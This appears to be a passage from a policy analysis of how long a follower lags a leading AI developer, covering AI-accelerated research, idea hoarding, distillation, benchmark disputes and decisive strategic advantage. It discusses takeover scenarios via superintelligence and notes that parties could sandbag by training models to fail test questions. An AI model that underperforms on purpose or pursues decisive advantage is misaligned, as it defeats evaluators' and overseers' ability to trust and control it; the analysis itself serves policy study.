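Below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies out. To reach 1, every extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. The calculation uses 9%, which comes from Anthropic employees' reports that Claude made them four times as productive, spread over 16 points of progress since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true result further below 1. However, they expect the effect of each extra point to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

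The self-ratings have risen since then. According to The Indian Express, employees' figure for the newest internal model is 12-fold, double what it was a few months earlier when they were using Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would pass the 15% threshold if fewer than about 4.5 ECI points separated the two models. Models would gain 4.5 points in a little over two months at 24 points a year, which is twice the frontier's rate in the year to April 2026. The newer ratings could therefore be close to the threshold, but they are no more reliable than the earlier ones, and employees' work is only one of the inputs to research. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors called the paper's calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

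*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a number that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Parties that waited for a clear rise in the ECI before shortening the lag could therefore act too late.

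The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it will keep speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the 1.9-fold estimate, took 11 weeks and included interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. Across that range, the parties would need a lag of between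 four and nine months to keep the gap that a 12-month lag produced before.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.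 By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. The weak point is the assumption that it compounds, since a single doubling of the pace fits a one-time jump just as well. An agreement could handle a one-time jump by halving the lag once, but compounding acceleration would require the parties to keep cutting it.

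Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, partly because he found, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI's progress on real tasks at OpenAI fell short of extrapolations from METR's chart. OpenAI's agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. OpenAI reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching a run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Yet the company's researchers clearly value them. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher offered 30% of the team's computing power.

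AI agents may also be taking the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will be very productive until it has cleared them. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and humans needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models date from earlier in 2026, so the result may understate what the newest ones can do.

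Most of the evidence for an acceleration comes from benchmarks and other well-specified tasks, where AI systems can easily check their own work. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in such areas, including software and mathematics, than in every area at once. A one-year lag could then mean a very large gap in programming, while the gap in work that is harder to check hardly changes. The follower might still have reason to worry, because programming skill also speeds up further AI research.

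Outsiders cannot check the METR findings in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic also commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A leader in a sharing agreement would have the same reason to withhold such details. The follower would need to know how fast the leader was progressing to judge what a one-year lag was worth, but the best evidence of that pace would also help the follower catch up.

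## Whether a lag stays constant without any agreement

The calculations so far assumed that the follower has nothing better than the leader's old models. But a schedule helps only while its lag is shorter than the unaided lag, meaning the lag the follower would have without an agreement. The schedule's value during an acceleration therefore depends on how the acceleration changes the unaided lag. If the unaided lag stays the same in months, the capability gap without a schedule widens just as it does with one. The unaided lag might also shrink or grow.

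### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a modest lead in AI could become decisive. A soft takeoff is a gradual transition to very powerful AI, which many people expected to keep rivals close together. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted for the sake of argument that the transition would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to that 30-year lead. A project that far ahead could have a decisive strategic advantage, and Kokotajlo put the chance of a single project or AI gaining one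 at 30% or more.

In Kokotajlo's first model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations is ahead even if its rivals together discover far more. He doubted that spies would close the gap, because people would still do the spying, at a human pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaks much more than an AI project.

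In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the best one's lead falls from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. A lead in ideas is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. A lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current number of ideas.

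In Kokotajlo's corrected model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to hoard each one or let everyone use it. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project hoards everything, the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace, so the leader's lead in time stays constant while its lead in ideas grows. He compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. Suppose each accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second squared until it reaches 30 metres per second. The first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 90 metres ahead once both are at full speed, but it stays three seconds ahead throughout.

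Now suppose only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90% are public. Kokotajlo likens the public ideas to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The first car's lead still grows slightly in metres but shrinks sharply in seconds.

For example, suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public, and the follower gains only the public ones. If the leader has 270 private ideas, it is three years ahead, because the follower would take three years to gain that many. If everything then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 900 ideas a year, and the same 270 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader now adds 100 private ideas a year, so after three years it has 570, more than double what it started with, but is less than eight months ahead. It would need 2,700 to be three years ahead again.

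If this continues for long enough, the follower ends up with about 90% of the leader's ideas, and its lag is the time it takes the leader's stock to grow from 90% of its present size to 100%. More generally, if the leader keeps a share $h$ of its new ideas secret and its stock doubles every $d$ months, the lag settles at

$$L = d \log_2 \frac{1}{1-h}$$

| Share of new ideas kept secret | Lag if the stock doubles every 12 months | Lag if it doubles every 3 months | Leader's stock as a multiple of the follower's |
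|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 0.5 months | 1.1 |
| 30% | 6.2 months | 1.5 months | 1.4 |
| 50% | 12 months | 3 months | 2 |
| 90% | 40 months | 10 months | 10 |

When progress speeds up and the secret share stays the same, the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, but the ratio of the leader's ideas to the follower's doesn't change. Under a fixed lag, that ratio grows. A reader of Kokotajlo's correction asked whether the power to dominate others might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied that a better model might be built that way. If it does depend on that lead, a follower whose lag shrank from 12 months to three in this way would be no safer.

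Automated AI research could also raise the secret share. Today a leading company gets many of the discoveries it uses from universities, rivals and published papers. If its own AI systems made most of the discoveries, it could keep most of them to itself. If the secret share rose from 10% to 50% while the doubling time fell from 12 months to three, then according to the table the lag would eventually grow from 1.8 months to 3, and the leader's stock would go from 1.1 times the follower's to twice the follower's. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

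The formula leaves out anything the follower discovers for itself. A follower that could automate its own research as well as the leader would stay a constant time behind, like Kokotajlo's second car. But his cars are identical, and a follower with fewer chips would accelerate more slowly, so the lag would grow.

### Would copying speed up too?

Secrecy matters less if the follower can copy quickly. Suppose the follower always needs four months to steal a model and put it to use, because people have to recruit an insider, get the files out and adapt them to different chips. Even if it steals every new model, it stays four months behind however fast the frontier moves, as it would under a scheduled lag. Theft could even become slower, because a laboratory that has replaced many of its staff with AI has fewer people who might leak or defect, and its AI systems could help guard its networks.

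On the other hand, AI could speed up theft and imitation as well as research. A follower's AI systems could look for weaknesses in the leader's networks, or take apart a new product and work out how it was made. Copying is usually easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues, so if both sides had equally good AI and it made invention 100 times as fast, it could plausibly speed up copying at least as much. During a rapid acceleration, though, a follower six months behind would have to copy with much weaker systems, and the product might be obsolete by the time it finished. In the discussion of his correction, Kokotajlo agreed that leaks and spying would probably not keep up with AI progress, but he was no longer sure that this would outweigh the tendency of time leads to shrink.

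The leader may also help its rival by selling access to its models. If it uses each model to build the next and sells access to the third generation, a follower could use that model to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first three. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use, selling only weaker or narrower ones, or limiting how much work customers can give them. But a project that refuses to sell its innovations gives up revenue, which Kokotajlo listed among the reasons a lead might shorten. In 2019 he thought the financial pressure would be weak, since investors had supported companies such as DeepMind for years without a profit.

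Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, is a weaker version of this and is already common. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports US government accusations that China uses it to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), attributes at least some of China's gains to distillation but says nobody outside knows how much. By one index, the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than the American ones since the autumn of 2025. That is consistent with distillation, but catching up may also be easier than advancing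 the frontier because the leader has already shown which approaches work.

Followers can start distilling a model on the day it is released, so distillation keeps pace with progress as long as the leader keeps releasing its best models. If the leader stopped releasing them, followers would lose this way of catching up just when they most needed it.

### Falling costs

Even a follower that copied nothing from the leader's models would eventually reach today's frontier, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to cheaper computing power and more efficient algorithms. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

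Falling costs have two effects in their model. Under the access effect, more developers can afford a given capability. Under the performance effect, everyone, including the largest investors, gets better performance for the same money. A new capability therefore appears first at the companies that spend most, then reaches smaller companies, and finally academics and individuals. By then, the largest investors have more capable systems.

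A faster fall in the cost of training can also shorten a lag without closing the gap. Suppose the leader spends eight times as much on training as the follower, and a given sum buys twice as much effective training every eight months. The follower needs three doublings, or 24 months, to match the leader's present model. If the doubling time falls to four months, the follower needs only 12 months. But the leader still spends eight times as much, so it still has eight times the effective computing power.

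The calculation assumes that both sides keep their budgets constant and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may develop hardware and algorithms that nobody else can use. Either of these would lengthen the lag.

The value of the leader's advantage depends on the task. Computers were recognising handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model adds little. Where performance hits a ceiling like this, the follower gradually catches up for practical purposes. In direct contests, however, a small edge can be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, in which a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. Cyber conflict between states may be similar, so even a short lag could matter a great deal there.

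### Looking backward and forward

A lag can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal if the lag is constant, as with the two cars on the motorway, but can differ widely if it isn't.

scaling01 calculated both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI of 155.5 put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had come out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. That range is the backward-looking lag. Smooth trend lines through each country's best models give a slightly longer one of 6.1 months.

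The forward-looking lag was much longer. scaling01 measured it from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026 and has an estimated ECI of 161. If the trend in China's best models continues, they will reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% band of about 9 to 14 months. The steeper trends of two companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, give just under nine months. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was far below its level. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, from 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks to the forward-looking lag.

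The measured lag also depends on the test. On the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Two people could therefore look at the same model in the same week and correctly say that China was six weeks or 11 months behind.

Parties negotiating a schedule would want the forward-looking lag, since it shows whether the follower would match the leader's newest model before the schedule delivered it. On the national trend, China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. A 12-month schedule counted from April 2026 would deliver the model a month after that, and a nine-month schedule would deliver it two months before. But if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its steeper trend, even nine months would be slightly too slow. The forward-looking lag is also only a forecast until the follower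 catches up, and it depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's estimates describe the past, as do those of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only skills used in cyberattacks.

| Comparison | Period | Backward-looking lag |
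|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, ECI (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber (AISI) | Models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

An earlier Epoch AI study found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months over much the same period, which is odd because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. The difference may be partly because the open-weight group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama. The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another probably also contributes.

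For the comparison between countries, Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. For the 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, it accounts for uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would be six months instead of four.

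The four-month lag came with a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The frontier has gained roughly 15 points a year since late 2024, so four months should mean a gap of only 5. The generous 5% rule helps to explain the difference, as do the jumps between models. The rule shortens the lag by counting a near miss as catching up, but it doesn't reduce the gap, which is the difference between the best open-weight and closed scores on each day. Under the stricter rule the lag is six months, which at the same pace would be 7.5 points, close to the measured gap. An agreement that converted months into points would have to specify what counts as catching up.

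The 14-month maximum in the comparison between countries shows another problem with backward-looking lags. No Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024. Because the American frontier had jumped to GPT-4's level in March 2023, a Chinese model only slightly worse than GPT-4 would have counted as 14 months behind. The lag was longest after a year in which the frontier had barely moved. This was also a rare case in which a 12-month schedule would have helped, since it would have delivered GPT-4 in March 2024, two months before China had anything better. The benefit would have been small because Chinese developers were already close.

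At other times the lag has depended on how recently the follower released a model. Until the follower releases something better, its backward-looking lag grows by a day every day. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September. Estimates made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore tend to show the lag at its shortest.

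AISI's tests suggest that the lag in cyber skills has shortened. AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on this test, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

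The lag narrowed even though AISI had seen rapid progress in frontier cyber skills up to February 2026. Followers seem to have kept up with that acceleration and gained time, as they would if most of the relevant ideas were public. However, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that the shorter lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. A backward-looking lag could stay short for months after the leader made a jump that the follower could not repeat.

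All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best systems. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. If leading laboratories began to hold back more of their strongest models, the public lag could stay at four months while the real lag grew.

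By late November 2026 there were signs that the lag was widening. Tom's Hardware reported that it could reach nine months, whereas in September Mozilla had estimated three to six months for open-weight models. The US government had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it had less computing power. American companies had also strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware gives no method for the nine-month figure, which depends on whether these measures slow Chinese developers down. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence had still put the best Chinese model within 3% of the leading American one on a single benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

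If the new restrictions are the cause, the leader can lengthen the unaided lag by policy, which would strengthen its position in negotiating a schedule. If China did fall nine months behind and stayed there, a 12-month schedule would still give it nothing new, but a six-month schedule would cut its lag by a third.

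## How to measure a gap, and how large a gap matters

If the parties based their agreement on capability instead of months, they would need a measure of the gap that both sides accepted. In 2026 the best American and Chinese models looked almost equal on one test and very far apart on another.

The smallest gap is Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure, which uses LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap had been about 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the comparison, wrote that the DeepSeek model delivers "comparable performance", though only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

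In late November, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index showed a much larger gap. Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, which can widen the gap between two models even if neither has changed. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the newly added benchmarks, including one that tracks how often a model is likely to make things up.

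The widest gaps come from July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The early stages include crashing the program, and in the last stage the attacker can run any code and so take over the target. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Zero successes in 41 attempts doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could never do it, because its true success rate could still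 be as high as about 7%.

The other test was the simulated corporate network that AISI had used before, which has a 32-step attack path. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable American model did so in seven. The network has no active defenders, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

| Measure | American models | Chinese model | American figure as a multiple | Source |
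|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench score | 83.4 | 81.1 | 1.03 | The Business Times |
| Artificial Analysis index | 65 | 47 | 1.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 1.7 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 2.4 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 7 | 1 | 7 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Full takeovers on 41 ExploitBench tasks | 20 | 0 | undefined | UK AISI and CAISI |

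The last four rows all describe the same Chinese model, and even a single test can give two very different estimates of the gap. On the simulated network, the leading American models were 1.7 times as good measured by steps, but the best of them was seven times as good measured by completed attacks. A government worried about its own networks would probably care more about the second figure.

When Kimi K3 came out, it was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but it did much worse at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but if it is right, a follower that learns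 from the leader's public models will look close behind on ordinary tests and be much further behind in whatever the leader withholds.

### Near the ceiling

A 3% difference on a benchmark can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose a test has 100 questions and both models answer the 80 easy ones correctly. If the leader also solves three of the 20 hard questions and the follower solves one, they score 83 and 81, almost exactly the LiveBench result. The leader solves three times as many hard questions, but the 80 easy ones keep the total scores close. LiveBench's overall scores can't show whether something like this happened.

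CAISI deals with part of this problem by measuring odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A leader with that advantage would get the following scores on tests of different difficulty:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 |
| 50% | 91% | 41 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 9 |
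| 99% | 99.9% | 1 |

The gap in ability is the same in every row, but it is easy to see only on the test of medium difficulty. Both sides fail at nearly everything on a very hard test, and the leader has no room to score much higher than the other on a very easy one.

The LiveBench scores are far enough below 100 to leave room for a large gap. If Anthropic's model had ten times the odds of answering correctly that DeepSeek's has, it would have scored about 98, so its 83.4 suggests that the two models are similar on these questions. However, the highest possible score may be below 100, for example because some of the answer keys are wrong. If it were 85, Anthropic's model would have 2.5 times the odds of DeepSeek's, instead of 1.2 times. The gap may also have shrunk from 15% to 3% partly because the leader had fewer questions left on which to improve.

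Percentages are also misleading on scales with an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI set two models at 130 and 150 on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which makes the weaker model's score 13% lower. If it had subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would be at 30 and 50, and the weaker model's score would be 40% lower. An agreement could sensibly state a gap in ECI points, but not as a percentage of an ECI score.

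### How test results go wrong

The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to use when comparing models. A follower that received Astra's weights without the supporting software might get only 62.7% on this benchmark, while the leader could still get 99.9%.

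Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the results. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Two parties could therefore agree on the model, the tasks and the test date and still disagree about whether the follower was level with the leader or 18 months behind.

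Testers also need proper access. Because of the way Moonshot's model was hosted, AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on it. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They tested the American models with the developers' safeguards switched off. The public versions would have looked weaker, because a model that refuses to write an attack scores zero even if it could write one. Outsiders can test a model that hasn't been released only if its developer cooperates.

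Today's developers have a commercial reason to score as high as they can. Under an agreement that capped the gap, both sides would have a reason to score low, because the leader would have less to share if the gap looked smaller and the follower would receive more if it looked larger. Either could submit a second-best model, use a poor harness or train its model to fail some of the questions, a practice known as sandbagging. Inspectors would find it hard to prove this was deliberate, because strict safeguards or a badly configured test can also lower a score.

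### Counting computing power instead

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is harder to fake in this way. Inspectors could estimate it from the number of chips, their type and how long they ran. A developer could hide some of its chips, but making the finished model perform badly would not lower the estimate.

But a count of computing power misses better algorithms. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses an estimate that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. At that rate, if both sides train with the same amount of compute but the leader's algorithms are a year ahead, inspectors would find no gap, even though the leader's model would be as good as if it had used four times as much compute.

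The error would be largest during an acceleration. Sytsma also uses a scenario from Eth and Davidson in which automated research shortens the doubling time for software to one or two months. A year's lead in algorithms would then be equivalent to 64 to about 4,000 times as much compute, but a count of calculations would still show the two sides as equal. Compute records would be more useful as a check on test scores, because a party that reported a mediocre model after an enormous training run would need to explain the mismatch.

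### A constant ratio or a threshold

Even if the parties could measure the gap perfectly, they would have to decide how large a gap they could tolerate. One view is that only the ratio matters, so a leader who stays twice as capable as the follower, for example, keeps the same advantage. Chess ratings work like this. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, whether both are beginners or both are grandmasters. If rivalry between states were similar, a fixed lag would be fair for as long as progress stayed steady, because it would keep the ratio constant.

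Chess players only have to beat each other, but a hacker has to beat a defence, which doesn't get weaker because the other side's hackers are less skilled. In ExploitBench, a model either takes control of the browser or doesn't. For abilities like this, a gap matters only if one side has crossed a threshold that the other has not.

The best-known version of the threshold view is Nick Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which he describes in *Superintelligence* as a project having a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes his argument. In past technological races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, a lead of that size probably won't be decisive. If the change takes days or weeks, the first project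 may finish before the second has begun. Even a second project that starts soon after the first could be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress would be fastest at the end.

On this view, the number of months matters only relative to the speed of the transition. Kokotajlo tries to find the same threshold under slower progress, estimating that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in a gradual takeoff. "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness*, applies the claim to military power, arguing that superintelligence would give an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

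The nuclear comparison also shows a weakness of the threshold view. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, a case of one side crossing a threshold alone. Readers of KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether that advantage was decisive. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. On the second reader's account, the United States had too few bombs for crossing the threshold to be decisive.

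In a guest passage alongside KatjaGrace's summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely. A large state would need a much smaller gain. One that began with a quarter of the world's resources would match everyone else combined if it became three times as productive, and any improvement would put it ahead of a rival its own size. The same gap between models could therefore be harmless if a small company had the better model but dangerous if a superpower did. KatjaGrace also notes that an AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many different parties controlled its copies.

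### Deployment and RAND's model

Christiano's argument suggests that the gap between models matters less than chips and adoption. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an online summary with the same title as the RAND report, argues that efficiency gains like this can close a capability gap without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

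Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: in the quality of their technology, in deployment (how much useful labour each economy gets from AI) and in hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. The gap in income per person is

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

where $\Delta x$ is the gap in quality, $\Delta z$ the gap in deployment, $\Delta\kappa$ the gap in ordinary capital, such as factories, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Quality and deployment enter the formula in the same way. With equal capital, a follower whose technology is half as good can therefore match the leader's income if deployment gives it twice as much effective labour per person.

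Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when it keeps feeding on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This can happen in several ways. Better AI may speed up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. Widespread use may generate data that improves the models, which leads to wider use. Or the leader may spend its extra income on hardware, which allows still more deployment. If the leader has enough hardware, the loop between use and improvement makes its lead grow when

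$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly deployment improves technology, and $\rho$ is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The other two terms are the rates at which the gaps in technology and deployment change on their own, and they are negative when the gaps tend to close. If both gaps would otherwise shrink at a rate of 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the lead grows if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both above 0.2. The leader can therefore extend its lead even while its knowledge leaks to the follower.

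Nobody knows what $\beta$ and $\rho$ would be for AI that can do any human job, so Sytsma drew these and other uncertain values at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader began each one with a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. In the runs where investment responded quickly to productivity, the results were:

| Length of the head start | Runs in which the gap tended to close | Runs with a 100-fold income gap by year 20 |
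|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

In the simulations, a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged again, which depended on the feedback loops. If the same holds for a sharing agreement, cutting the lag from 24 months to three could make a runaway lead less extreme without preventing it. The comparison is loose, though, because a head start in the simulations is a period in which the leader gains ground, not a fixed delay between models.

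The percentages also depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. A lead in technology reinforces itself whenever $\lambda_x$ is above zero. Sytsma's range for $\lambda_x$ runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so five eighths of it is above zero. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore have had a self-reinforcing lead in technology, and 1,942 of those, or about 78%, ended with a 100-fold income gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5%. In 80 of those 82, reinvesting income in hardware was the main cause.

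Sytsma shows that deployment and hardware can produce a runaway lead by themselves, but they rarely produced an extreme one in the simulations. A gap between models mattered a great deal when it caused further widening. If that result holds outside the simulations, a schedule that stopped the capability gap from growing could remove the most dangerous feedback loop. A fixed lag would not stop the gap from growing while progress was accelerating.

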